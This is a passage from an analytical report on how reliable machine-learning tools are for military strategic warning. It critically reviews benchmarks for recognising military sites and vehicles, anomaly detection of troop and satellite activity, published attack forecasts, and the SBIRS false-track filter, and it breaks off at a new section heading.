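Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *RRS-10K*, evaluating 43 vision-language models on 10,738 military images from 24 countries. The images show launch sites, training grounds, radar stations, ports, barracks and airports.

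| Task | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the detailed type of site | 88% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Infer what the site is used for | 67% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Count objects | 64% | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking |
| Mark the position of a described object | 50% | GPT-5.4 |

The models did best at identifying the type of site, which is the task that matters least for strategic warning. Analysts usually know already that a site is a garrison, and want to know how many launchers are in it and where they are parked. No model did well on every task. GPT-5.4 named the type of site correctly only 41% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash scored zero at marking positions. That zero may partly reflect the coordinate format the test required, since many otherwise capable models also scored zero or close to it. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage in marking positions, because Lai and colleagues used it to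 draft the descriptions of the objects, which people then corrected. They report scores by task and not by type of object, so the scores don't show whether the models did better on ships than on aircraft or vehicles. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what is possible now.

One set of questions was designed to trick the models into reporting a facility that was not in the picture. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model at naming sites, scored 87% on these questions, while several models that were worse at naming sites scored above 98%. A government that chose its software by how well it named sites could end up with more false detections.

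Purpose-built detectors still seem better than general vision-language models at locating objects. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes a detector, trained on aircraft, whose precision stayed high until it was set to catch nearly all of them. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) found that general vision-language models often produced many false detections when used to locate cars in aerial images of a new area, and did much worse than a detector adapted to that area. A sensible design might use a detector to find and count objects and a vision-language model to describe the scene around them.

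### Why accuracy falls outside the test

The largest measured drops in accuracy come from radar images. For more than 25 years the main test has been MSTAR, an American set of radar images of ten types of vehicle, mostly tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other fighting vehicles. Neural networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of the test images, but these images are very similar to the training images. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists one serial number per type, so the T-72 in the test set is the same individual tank as the T-72 in the training set, seen from an angle two degrees lower.

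Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the middle of every MSTAR picture, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these pictures still identified the missing vehicle's type 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training and test pictures share the same kind of background, so the network can use it to tell the types apart, but this would not help it on any other ground.

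Shaya measured the effect of new surroundings with a newer dataset, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which has radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. Shaya trained a network on two open settings, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it in a city, a factory and woodland. Accuracy fell from 97% to 23%. When Shaya blacked out everything except the vehicle and its immediate surroundings, accuracy in the new settings rose to 31%, so the background had caused some of the errors. A different network, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 other radar images, reached only 17%.

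Viewing angle had a similar effect. Shaya trained networks on images taken at one downward angle and tested them at others.

| Difference from the training angle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83–89% |
| 15° | 58% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Spreading a fixed number of training images over more angles did not help. Satellites photograph the same garrison from different angles on different passes, so a change in the reported number of launchers could come from the satellite's position.

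The problem may be smaller for warning than these drops suggest. Shaya's networks had to tell 40 types apart, including different models of small car, and telling a launcher from a car should be easier in a new place. But an analyst needs the software to tell a launcher from a heavy lorry of the same length, and those look similar.

Developers also have few pictures of real launchers, and Shaya found that missing training images could do more harm when only some vehicle types lack them. When no vehicle type had training images within 45° of the test angle, accuracy was 22%. When most types had images at the test angle, accuracy on the few that didn't was only 9%, because the network classified most of them as types it had been trained on from that angle. Lorries are easier to photograph from every direction than missile launchers, so software may label a launcher as a lorry. It could also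 label an unfamiliar new lorry as a launcher for the same reason.

One common remedy is synthetic data. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that military datasets are often small and sensitive, and that developers have traditionally filled the gaps by rendering detailed 3D models of vehicles in varied surroundings. According to its review of earlier work, the extra images clearly improve detection, and the size of the improvement depends on how realistic and varied they are. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, warns that software trained on artificial launchers may wrongly report ordinary vehicles that resemble them. This seems most likely when the artificial launchers are slightly inaccurate, and designers may not know where the errors are if the real launcher is secret or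 newly built.

Evidence on weather is much thinner. The crew that collected the *ATRNet-STAR* images flew a drone mostly at night, in light wind and without rain or snow, so even this demanding dataset cannot show how wet ground or snow would affect results. Its images, with a resolution of 12 to 15 cm, are also far sharper than most satellite pictures, and the crew parked the vehicles well apart. Marcum and colleagues left out the 5.5% of their imagery with a resolution of 2 metres or coarser, so low resolution is another gap in the evidence.

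In the Missouri work, a network trained and tested on Chinese missile sites was over 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained and tested on sites worldwide, although it had less than a twentieth as many examples. Chinese sites look more like each other than like sites elsewhere. A separate detector for each country might therefore work better, but it could lose accuracy if that country changed how it built its sites.

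### Decoys, camouflage and adversarial examples

An opponent can cause errors on purpose, using camouflage, which mostly causes misses, or decoys, which are meant to cause false detections. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but the official American survey of the air war, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most or all of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, tanker lorries with the same infrared and radar signatures as launchers, or other vehicles. People made those identifications, but software would have had the same difficulty, because a classifier can't distinguish objects that look identical in the images it is given.

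A state may scatter decoys solely to protect its launchers from attack. Software that counts the decoys as launchers will then report a larger dispersal than took place, making a defensive measure look like preparation for war.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool software, can hide a real weapon or make a harmless object register as one. Loss also mentions a slower method, in which an opponent plants misleading examples in the training data so that the software misclassifies targets once it is in use.

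Defences give partial protection. Training software on altered images works best against the kinds of alteration its developers anticipated. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, the best models scored 80% on images with added noise and 83% on images with random areas covered. These results are relevant to a dirty lens or a passing cloud, but an opponent who chooses what to alter is a harder test than random damage. In the second Missouri search, checking for component parts removed 88% of the false detections. This check protects against accidental look-alikes, but a convincing decoy site would have the parts too. A person who looks at the original image can catch many alterations that fool only software, and a second type of sensor can expose a decoy designed to fool one type of sensor. Neither gives much protection against a decoy good enough to fool people and several sensors, as the coalition's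 experience in Iraq suggests.

### Can software track mobile launchers?

Analysts disagree about whether these tools will let a state track another's mobile launchers. Loss presents the optimistic case using a study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press of a hypothetical crisis with North Korea. They calculated that 20 radar satellites could view at least 90% of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, and that eight well-placed drones could constantly watch about 97% of the road network. Outside analysts have already found many of North Korea's missile bases using commercial images. If the remaining obstacle is that there are too many images for people to examine, software seems the obvious solution.

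Loss doubts, for several reasons, Lieber and Press's assumption that any launcher their sensors captured would also be identified. Pictures of launchers are scarce compared with pictures of other vehicles, so a program can raise its accuracy by hardly ever reporting a launcher. A picture also doesn't show what a vehicle is for. Opponents will keep changing how they hide, and a program that performs well in simulations may not perform well against something new.

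Some of these objections have weakened since 2019. The Missouri team had already found that 94 real pictures were enough to train a good detector of missile sites, and the best model in Lai and colleagues' test inferred a site's purpose two times out of three. The objection about new conditions has held up well, because accuracy fell so far in Shaya's tests when the ground or the angle changed. Defenders of Lieber and Press can fairly reply that sensors have improved enormously since the 1991 hunt for Scuds in Iraq. Loss himself cites work arguing that the hunt is a poor guide to modern missile forces.

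Much depends on what the tracking is for. A state planning to destroy another's nuclear forces in one blow has to find every launcher. Suppose there are 30, each with an independent 97% chance of being under watch, and that the software recognises every one it sees. The chance of finding all 30 is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. If the software recognised only 81%, the recall of Köksal and Alatan's model on missile sites, the chance would fall below 0.1%. On these numbers Loss is right that software cannot offer the certainty such an attack requires. (He adds that a leader who already expected to be attacked might settle for less.)

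Strategic warning needs far less than this. Finding 24 of 30 launchers is enough for an analyst who wants to know whether most of a division has left its garrisons. But false detections matter more in warning than in targeting, because an analyst who counts 40 lorries as launchers may report a mobilisation that is not happening, while a military planner who targets a lorry by mistake wastes a weapon. The published dispute is mostly about whether launchers can be hidden, so it barely covers false detections, the error that would cause a false alarm.

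For warning, the evidence best supports using software to count vehicles in the open at a known garrison. It should be fairly reliable there, because the background is familiar and developers can collect many earlier images for training. It is likely to be much worse at finding the same vehicles once they have scattered. Even with 50 satellite passes a day, the average gap would be 29 minutes, long enough for a launcher moving at 40 km/h to travel 19 km.

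### From a benchmark to a war

Benchmarks use fixed sets of images, but in a war an opponent would try to make its forces look different from those images. Crews might cover their vehicles, mix with civilian traffic or use equipment they had kept hidden in peacetime. Most of the tests described here also omit part of the task. Shaya's networks received small images that each contained one vehicle, so they never had to decide whether a vehicle was present. The Missouri teams searched an archive of good-quality images rather than that day's satellite images, which might be poor or incomplete.

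Marcum and colleagues found that even a person often could not tell from a single image whether a missile site was active, temporarily empty or abandoned. Correctly detecting a site may therefore not settle the important question of whether it is in use.

A military could get closer to wartime conditions by sending its own launchers out to hide and having its analysts search for them. This would test the software on real vehicles and deception, but the crews would be using their own country's equipment, roads and habits. Loss argues that the only full test is to use the system against the forces it is meant to find. With nuclear launchers, that test would risk escalation.

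## Tests of anomaly detection on troop and force movements

Anomaly detection is harder to test than image recognition. Researchers can test a classifier on thousands of labelled images of lorries, but they have very few examples of preparations for war on which to test an anomaly detector.

### Building a pattern of life

The simplest pattern of life is the average and spread of a year's daily vehicle counts at one garrison. A better one also records the date and weather for each count, since cloud can make a full yard look empty. Software then groups the counts by regular influences such as the day of the week and the season. It scores each new count only against counts from the same group, because forty vehicles may be normal on a Tuesday in March but unusual on a Sunday in August.

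Finer groups make the comparison fairer but leave less data for it, because a year contains only four or five Tuesdays in March. More frequent images help only partly. According to *Satellite warriors* in Photonics Focus, the satellite company BlackSky can photograph a site up to 15 times a day. That is enough to learn how a garrison changes between morning and evening, but a year of such images still contains only one autumn exercise.

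Another approach describes each day as a mixture of typical days. *IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) applied it to the movements of individual people. It extracted six typical days from an American travel survey, including a nine-to-five working day, a school day and a day at home. The detector predicts a person's usual mixture from past behaviour and flags days that don't fit it. An office worker's Saturday shopping trip therefore wouldn't trigger it, but a string of unexplained late-night stops would.

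A missile regiment could similarly have maintenance days, leave days and exercise days. The detector would then raise fewer false alarms about exercises, but it would also be more likely to miss attack preparations that looked like an exercise.

Researchers have almost no real movement data with the true anomalies marked, even for civilians. Stanford, He and colleagues (2024), in *NUMOSIM*, call accurate marking nearly impossible at large scale, so they simulated 200,000 residents of Los Angeles. Detectors are trained on four weeks of normal movement and tested on four more weeks, into which the team inserted anomalies. Some anomalies are single events, and others are changes of habit in which no single visit looks odd, such as a monthly visit that becomes weekly. *Uncertainty-aware Human Mobility Modeling and Anomaly Detection* (2024) also relies on simulated data, for the same reason.

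Simulation produces a clear score for every detector, but only on the kinds of disruption the designers thought of. Four weeks is also a very short record of military activity, and a detector with no older data would treat every annual exercise as new.

### How an autoencoder scores a day

Many anomaly detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the original from them. Compression loses information, so the network usually reconstructs combinations of values that were common in its training data better than others. The detector flags inputs with a large reconstruction error as anomalies.

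In an invented example, software counts the lorries and staff cars at a garrison. On normal days there are twice as many lorries as cars, such as 40 and 20 or 30 and 15. The network has to compress each pair into a single number, k, so it learns to reconstruct 2k lorries and k cars. It therefore reproduces a day with 40 lorries and 20 cars unchanged.

Then one morning there are 20 lorries and 35 cars, perhaps because crews have come in and driven half the lorries away. No value of k fits. The closest is 15, which gives 30 lorries and 15 cars, so the error is

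(20 − 30)² + (35 − 15)² = 500

Developers measure the errors on ordinary days and set a threshold some number of standard deviations above their average. If ordinary errors average 20 with a standard deviation of 15, a threshold three standard deviations above the average is 65, and this day's error is far higher. Unlike a plain vehicle count, the method can catch an odd combination of numbers even when each is within its normal range.

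The network can also miss large changes in the size of the force. If the garrison empties completely, the counts are 0 and 0, which the network reconstructs perfectly with k = 0. It would also perfectly reconstruct 200 lorries and 100 cars, five times the usual force. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) showed that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from all the normal data, and they connected the problem to more complex networks through experiments on tabular data and images. A check on the total number of vehicles would catch both cases, so a careful designer would run it alongside the network.

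### Russian satellites before the invasion of Ukraine

Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, used autoencoders to test whether Russian satellites had behaved unusually before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They used public orbital records, which give six numbers describing the shape and orientation of each satellite's orbit and the satellite's position along it. They trained a separate model for each of 2,544 Russian objects and counted an observation as anomalous if any of the six numbers exceeded the threshold.

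The team compared an isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random divisions of the data can separate from the rest, with four neural networks, three of them autoencoders. Nobody knew which orbital changes were truly abnormal, so the team labelled the data with a simple statistical rule for outliers and scored each method on its agreement with the rule. These scores do not measure how well a method detects preparations for war. The best autoencoder scored 0.764 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the much simpler isolation forest scored 0.758.

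Kurtenbach and colleagues then used the best autoencoder to compare three periods.

| Period | Share of observations flagged |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 24 February to 23 August 2021 | 0.19% |
| The six months before the invasion | 3.01% |
| The two years after the invasion | 27.83% |

Flags rose from about 9 a day in the baseline to about 144 a day before the invasion. Communications satellites and satellites with no identified mission produced the most flags, though they were also the two largest groups. Flags on navigation and surveillance satellites rose more gradually. Kurtenbach and colleagues conclude that Russian activity in orbit changed significantly before the war and that similar changes could help warn of future wars.

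The baseline undermines this conclusion. The team trained the model on data up to 23 August 2021, so the whole baseline lies inside the training data. A model normally reconstructs the data it learned from better than new data, so flags would probably have increased after that date whatever Russia was doing. They rose from 671 in August to 4,297 in September, the first full month after training ended.

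The continued rise after the invasion could reflect a wartime change in behaviour or distribution shift, with orbits moving steadily away from those in the training data. Drag from thin air makes satellites in low orbit sink, and rising solar activity in these years increased that drag. One of the clearest anomalies came from SamSat-218D, a small teaching satellite built by a university in Samara. The number of orbits it completed per day rose very quickly just before the invasion. Drag also causes such a rise as it pulls a small satellite down towards re-entry, and may fully explain the anomaly.

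The statistical test gives a probability of practically zero that the difference between the baseline and the following six months arose by chance. But it treats 1.7 million observations as independent, when successive readings from one satellite are nearly identical. Even without this flaw, the test would show only that the rates differed, and the training cut-off is enough to make them differ.

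Better controls would be easy to run because the data are public. The team could pretend the invasion happened on a date in 2019, train the models on the years before it and check whether flags still rise after that date. It could also run the same analysis on another country's satellites over the same months, or on dead Russian satellites, which cannot manoeuvre. The selection rules did not require a satellite to be working, so some of the 2,544 may already be dead. Russia may well have repositioned satellites for the war, but this study cannot distinguish that from the effects of its own design.

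### The American warning experiments

The best-known American trials of such software are the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The first, in December 2020, was a table-top exercise that tested AI alerts about a major rival's force movements, according to U.S. Northern Command (2021), the headquarters responsible for defending the American homeland. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, took part. The second, in March 2021, included all 11 top American military commands and tested three programs called Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia. The third, in July, used a scenario involving a threat to supply routes such as the Panama Canal. Air University's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment* describes the experiment's first stage as a search for earlier indications and warnings.

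General Glen VanHerck, who then led both NORAD and Northern Command, explained the method to reporters in *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). Software learns the average number of cars in a car park at a place of interest. It alerts operators when the count moves outside limits they have set, and they can then direct a satellite to take a closer look. VanHerck suggested that machines could also count the aircraft on an airfield, or tell whether a submarine was getting ready to leave. He said the gain in warning was "not minutes and hours, I'm talking days."

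VanHerck also stressed that the information was not new, because it came from existing images that analysts might take days to study and report on. If the extra days come from removing that delay, the claim is believable but modest. If software examines an image on Monday that an analyst would have reached on Thursday, it gives three more days' notice of whatever the image shows. It cannot give notice of preparations that are not visible in the image, and the gain is small at sites so important that analysts look at them straight away.

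A reporter asked whether such alerts could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. VanHerck thought the opposite, because people would still make the decisions, and earlier knowledge would let them telephone the other side or position forces before they were under pressure to react. Telephoning seems a good use of an uncertain alert, but moving forces is riskier because the other side may also be monitoring for signs of military activity.

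VanHerck did not say how many alerts were false, how many movements the software missed or how well analysts would have done without it. A scenario written around a hostile move also gives the software few chances to raise a false alarm. Much of the third experiment is classified, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021), so better figures may exist but not be public.

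The Pentagon's AI office relaunched the series in January 2023 (Dietlin, 2023, *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*). Later rounds seem to have focused more on sharing data between commands than on warning. The thirteenth left data-sharing equipment in the Pacific for real operations (DefenseScoop, 2025, *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes*). *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress in the wider effort to connect its commands, and that few people knew what its experiments had taught.

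### A thousand sites at once

Watching one car park is much easier than watching all of them. Suppose software checks 1,000 sites every day and has a false-flag rate of 0.1%, meaning that on a normal day each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flag. This sounds excellent, but it produces

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false flag a day

on average. Analysts could live with that. They would probably worry more about several flags on the same day, which is roughly what a mobilisation would look like. If the sites are independent, the number of false flags per day follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1, and the chance of five or more is

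1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.0037

or one day in 273. The system would therefore report five or more unusual sites about every nine months by chance alone.

Conditions at real sites often change together. A public holiday empties many garrisons at once, a national exercise fills the roads around them, and a snowstorm changes how they all look. Suppose that such events raise the false-flag rate to 1% at every site on 20 days a year. Those days would average 10 false flags each, and the chance of five or more would be about 97%. Over the year, the average false-flag rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.15%, but days with five or more flags would go from one every nine months to about 21 a year. A developer who reported only the average rate would conceal nearly all of this change.

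If the 1,000 sites are divided among 20 military districts of 50 sites each, five independent false positives would fall in the same district on the same day less than once in ten thousand years. An analyst who found such a cluster could safely assume a common cause. But exercises and storms can also produce regional clusters, so the cluster alone would be weak evidence that the cause was hostile.

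Analysts can reduce false alarms from some common causes by entering holidays and announced exercises in the calendar, comparing each site with its neighbours and removing weather effects before scoring. Each correction makes some real preparations harder to detect, especially if an attacker uses a holiday or an announced exercise as cover.

### Forecasts of the 2022 invasion

Some companies say their software can already predict an attack. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reported that the Californian firm Rhombus Power had predicted the invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty, for an American government client. The firm's system draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data, including news and satellite images. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023)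 that in late 2021 the system picked out important locations with unusual activity, then examined purchases and other habits there, which resembled those of people "preparing for the long haul".

Neither account includes the method, the firm's other forecasts or the date by which it expected the invasion. Without the other forecasts, one success is weak evidence. A firm that gave an 80% chance of war at every large build-up would also have been right in 2022. It would be most useful to know what the system predicted in April 2021, when Russian forces also gathered near Ukraine but did not invade.

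The forecast may also not have been fully independent. It came in late October 2021, four months before the invasion, when American intelligence agencies were reaching the same view. A system that analyzes news from around the world could have picked up hints of their conclusions.

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by American and British research centres, calls the Rhombus prediction "reportedly accurate" but sees clear promise in it and in Raven Sentry, an American military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Raven Sentry is easier to test because insurgents attack often enough for a forecaster to build up a record.

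The overall finding in April 2025 was that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. The two obstacles named were a shortage of data and the difficulty of anticipating leaders' decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a stronger model might use the data better, but it would still have few past invasions to learn from.

Forecasts picked out after the event also look better than they were. *xAI’s Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) describes four chatbots' predictions of when Iran would be struck, which a newspaper published on 25 February 2026. Grok made the headline because it correctly chose 28 February. ChatGPT chose 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March, and Claude 7 or 8 March. Together they had named seven of the following 14 days. If the strikes had been equally likely on any of those 14 days, there was a 50% chance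 that one of the four would be right.

Researchers who test a detector on a past war make similar choices without meaning to cheat. They know which war to study and when it began, and they can try several methods, time windows and measurements before reporting the ones that worked. Kurtenbach and colleagues, for example, looked for pairs of orbital measurements that moved together before the invasion. Six measurements, three orbit heights and four main satellite types give 180 pairs to check, and some would appear strongly related by chance. An analyst in September 2021 would have had the same flags without knowing that a war was coming, and would have needed to compare them with flags from months when no war followed.

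### Two Russian build-ups

Russia's two troop build-ups near Ukraine in 2021 were close to a natural experiment for anomaly detection. In March and April, Russia moved a large force towards Ukraine, described the movement as a readiness exercise and then announced that the troops would return to their bases. It began building up forces again in the autumn, again spoke of exercises, and invaded in February 2022. A detector that compared vehicle counts with those from a normal year should have correctly flagged both build-ups as unusual, but officials who took the flags to mean war would have been wrong about the first.

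Exercises are hard to tell from attack preparations because armies use them to rehearse what they would do in a war, and an attacker has every reason to make its preparations look like an exercise. Exercises also far outnumber invasions, so by Bayes' rule even a good classifier would flag more exercises than real attacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that most datasets on conflicts and instability hold a few dozen cases, or hundreds at best, when tens of thousands would be ideal.

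It is unclear whether a warning of war based on the spring 2021 build-up should count as correct or as a false alarm. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the CIA learned a great deal about the invasion plan but never established when Vladimir Putin decided on it. Some of its analysts later judged the first half of 2020 most likely. If they are right, the build-up may have been a rehearsal or an early step, and software that reported preparations for war would have been at least partly right. If Putin decided later, the same report would have been a false alarm, even though the images would be identical.

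The satellite study covers the whole spring build-up, but those months were part of the baseline data used to train the model. The very low flag rate in the spring is therefore almost no evidence that Russia moves its satellites before a real war and leaves them alone for a show of force. Evidence of such a difference would have been extremely valuable.

Software that compares different kinds of evidence might do better. *Multi-Modal Battlefield Anomaly Detection for AI-Enabled Situational Awareness* proposes flagging cases where written reports describe routine conditions but images show unusual troop movements. It reports no results yet. An announced exercise would be a hard case for this method because the announcement and the images would agree.

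The evidence that best distinguished the two build-ups came very late. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control expert at the Middlebury Institute in California, told Photonics Focus that he and his colleagues had watched Russian camps near Ukraine on radar satellite images. The day before the invasion, armoured vehicles that had been parked as if for a long stay were lining up on a road near Belgorod. The team told reporters to expect an invasion within 24 to 48 hours. At about 3:30 a.m., it found a traffic jam in the same place on Google Maps, and the war began within hours. Lewis said the traffic jam was significant only because the team already knew an armoured unit was there.

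The forecast was made before the event, and the anomaly that prompted it was simple enough for software to detect. But the forecast came from people who already suspected an invasion, and it gave at most a day or two of warning. Months earlier, when a warning would have been more useful, the images showed forces that could either attack or go home. Putin could also have changed his mind after the forces were in place.

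Kurtenbach and colleagues suggest running their method on military exercises next. Exercises are common enough that researchers could measure how often a detector mistakes one for preparations for war, provided they fix the threshold beforehand and keep the test months out of the training data. The miss rate would remain very uncertain because there are so few invasions to test the detector on.

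## Machine learning in missile-warning systems

Machine learning is better suited to missile warning than to analysing troop movements, because infrared satellites have recorded thousands of real launches that software can learn from. The best-documented example is False Track Reduction, a filter that the defence company Northrop Grumman developed for the US Space Force, which runs the country's missile-warning satellites.

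### The False Track Reduction filter

The filter works on data from the Space Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. Its six main satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, where each keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and constantly watches the same region. Several more sensors follow elongated orbits that cover the far north. SBIRS operated alongside an older series of satellites, which the US military first launched in 1970, until the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026).

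When a sensor picks up a moving source of heat, software on the ground links successive detections into a track, and an operator judges whether it is a missile. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. The team that maintains the satellites' ground software proposed a machine-learning filter and won $3 million for it in an internal competition. The filter examines dozens of features of each track, such as its speed, altitude and motion, and uses records of past events to classify the track as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and discarded no real event.

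Together, the two monthly figures imply

6,500 / 1,201 ≈ 5.4 real events a month

and an 80% cut would leave

1,200 × 0.2 = 240 false tracks for each real one

An operator would then see a new track every 33 minutes on average, instead of every six or seven. That would make a long shift much easier, but a track that passed the filter would still have only a 1 in 241 chance of being real.

The false tracks that Sodders calls "false alarms" are not false alarms to leaders. The 2011 Strategic Command manual that Hayes analysed separates detection (picking an event out of the background noise) from discrimination (deciding whether it threatens anyone the United States protects). Command centres are notified only after both steps. The manual uses the term "false report" only for a report that an operator has released about an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria. Almost all of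 the 1,200 false tracks presumably end well before an operator releases a report.

"Real" is just as broad. It includes missile tests, missiles fired in other countries' wars, and probably space rockets, since they look much the same in infrared. The manual has a special category for American and Canadian launches that the sensors will probably detect. So a real event is very rarely an attack on the United States or its allies, and the filter does not separate attacks from other real events.

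An 80% cut in false tracks would probably cut false reports to commanders by less than 80%, because the tracks that are easiest to filter out are those that least resemble missiles, and operators would probably have dismissed most of them anyway. Hard cases, such as the sunlight that Soviet warning software reported as missiles in 1983, are the most likely to get past the filter. The main benefit may be that operators have more time to examine these cases.

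### How much the trial can show

The most important result is that the filter lost no real events in the trial, because discarding a real launch does more harm than letting a false track through. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of real tracks in the trial, which the Space Force has not published. If the mix was the same as in daily operation, the trial contained about 83 real tracks (100,000 / 1,201).

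Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases, called the rule of three. If something has not failed in n independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that gives

3 / 83 ≈ 3.6%

A filter that loses one real launch in 28 could therefore still get a perfect score on this test. At 5.4 real events a month, it would lose about one launch every five months. To show a loss rate below 0.1%, the Space Force would need to test the filter on about 3,000 real tracks and lose none.

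Other official counts, however, are much higher than five real events a month. SBIRS detected nearly a thousand missile launches in 2019, according to Air Force Times' *Liftoff to orbit in under an hour*. That is about 80 a month, or about 15 times the 5.4 that the two published figures imply. Grim's *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* quotes a general who said in July 2025 that the Space Force's missile-warning unit had tracked thousands of launches in two years, which also means at least 80 a month. Everstine's *Spacecom* reports more than 11,000 launches tracked in the war in Ukraine alone, though other sensors may have contributed to that total.

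The 1,200-to-one ratio might describe raw tracks, with 6,500 being the number left after some earlier screening. Or the Space Force may count a salvo of fifty rockets as one event. Officials clearly don't all use "event" the same way. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* gives 8,000 infrared events for all of 2014, and the general Grim quotes put the total at "tens of thousands" over two years, while 6,500 a month would come to 156,000 over the same length of time.

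The choice greatly affects what the trial proves. Each case in the table is based on the assumption that the trial had the same mix as daily operation.

| Assumption | Real events a month | All events a month | Real tracks in the trial | Highest loss rate compatible with no losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both published figures are right | 5 | 6,500 | 83 | 3.6% |
| 80 of the 6,500 events are real | 80 | 6,500 | 1,230 | 0.24% |
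| 80 events are real, each with 1,200 false tracks | 80 | 96,000 | 83 | 3.6% |

In the worst case, the filter would miss about one launch every five months under either of the first two assumptions, and about three a month under the last.

Even these limits may make the filter look more reliable than it is. The rule of three assumes that tracks are independent, but launches of the same missile from the same place look alike, so fifty of them may provide little more evidence than a few. The strength of the result also depends on whether the engineers tested the filter on tracks they had not used to build it, which Sodders does not specify. If they chose the filter's threshold after seeing the results, they could have set it just low enough to keep every real track. That would guarantee zero losses, and the trial would have measured only how many false tracks the filter could remove at that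 setting. A different threshold or set of tracks might explain why Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, gives the reduction as 70%, which would leave 360 false tracks for each real one.

The trial also covered only past launches. John Stengel, the Northrop director responsible for the software, told C4ISRNET that when a country modifies a weapon or introduces a new one, the developers have to add it to the training data. Until they do, the filter classifies the missile by its resemblance to older ones. It is more likely to discard a launch if the missile has a dimmer exhaust or an unusual flight path, even though intelligence officers would most want to see such launches.

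How much a lost track matters depends on the attack. If each missile had an independent 3.6% chance of being lost, the system would still track about 96 missiles in an attack of 100, more than enough for a warning. A lost track matters more when the attack is a single missile, or when a fault affects every missile of one type. Troops within range of a short-range missile are most at risk, because they may get no other warning.

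### Hiding a track or labelling it

Accounts differ on what the software does with a track it classifies as false. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events shown to operators. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would mark a track as doubtful but still show it to the operator, who would decide.

If the software hides the track of a real launch, no operator can correct the mistake, and the launch goes unreported unless another sensor detects it. For a long-range missile, that could mean waiting several minutes for radar. If the software only labels the track as false, an operator can overrule it, but the number of tracks on the screen stays the same. Operators would also have little reason to check the labels, because even if the filter mislabelled 3.6% of real launches, only about one in 27,000 of the tracks it marked as false would be real. A labelled track might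 therefore get little more attention than a hidden one.

Still, the filter should be compared with operators working alone, who must also miss some launches when 1,200 tracks in 1,201 are false. Suppose, using invented figures, that an overloaded operator misses 2% of real launches and a less busy one misses 0.5%. The filter could then lose up to about 1.5% of real launches without the whole system missing more than before. The Space Force must have some idea of its operators' miss rate, because the manual classes every unreported launch as a "mission failure", but it has not published that rate.

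### Is it in service?

The Space Force planned to accept Northrop's software by the end of March 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gives 2025 as the date for the software's first operational use, and says the 80% reduction in false missile tracks is for the geosynchronous satellites. The figure may not apply to the sensors that watch the far north, which a missile flying between Russia and the United States would cross.

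The Space Force does not appear to have announced that the software entered service. Northrop Grumman still calls it a "concept" on its website. *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary* (Sodders, August 2026), a review of achievements at the command that buys the Space Force's satellites, covers SBIRS but does not mention the filter, though such a list could easily omit a $5.4 million project. The Space Force may have introduced the software quietly, cancelled it, or moved the idea into the larger system that has begun to replace the old ground software.

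### FORGE and the price of sensitivity

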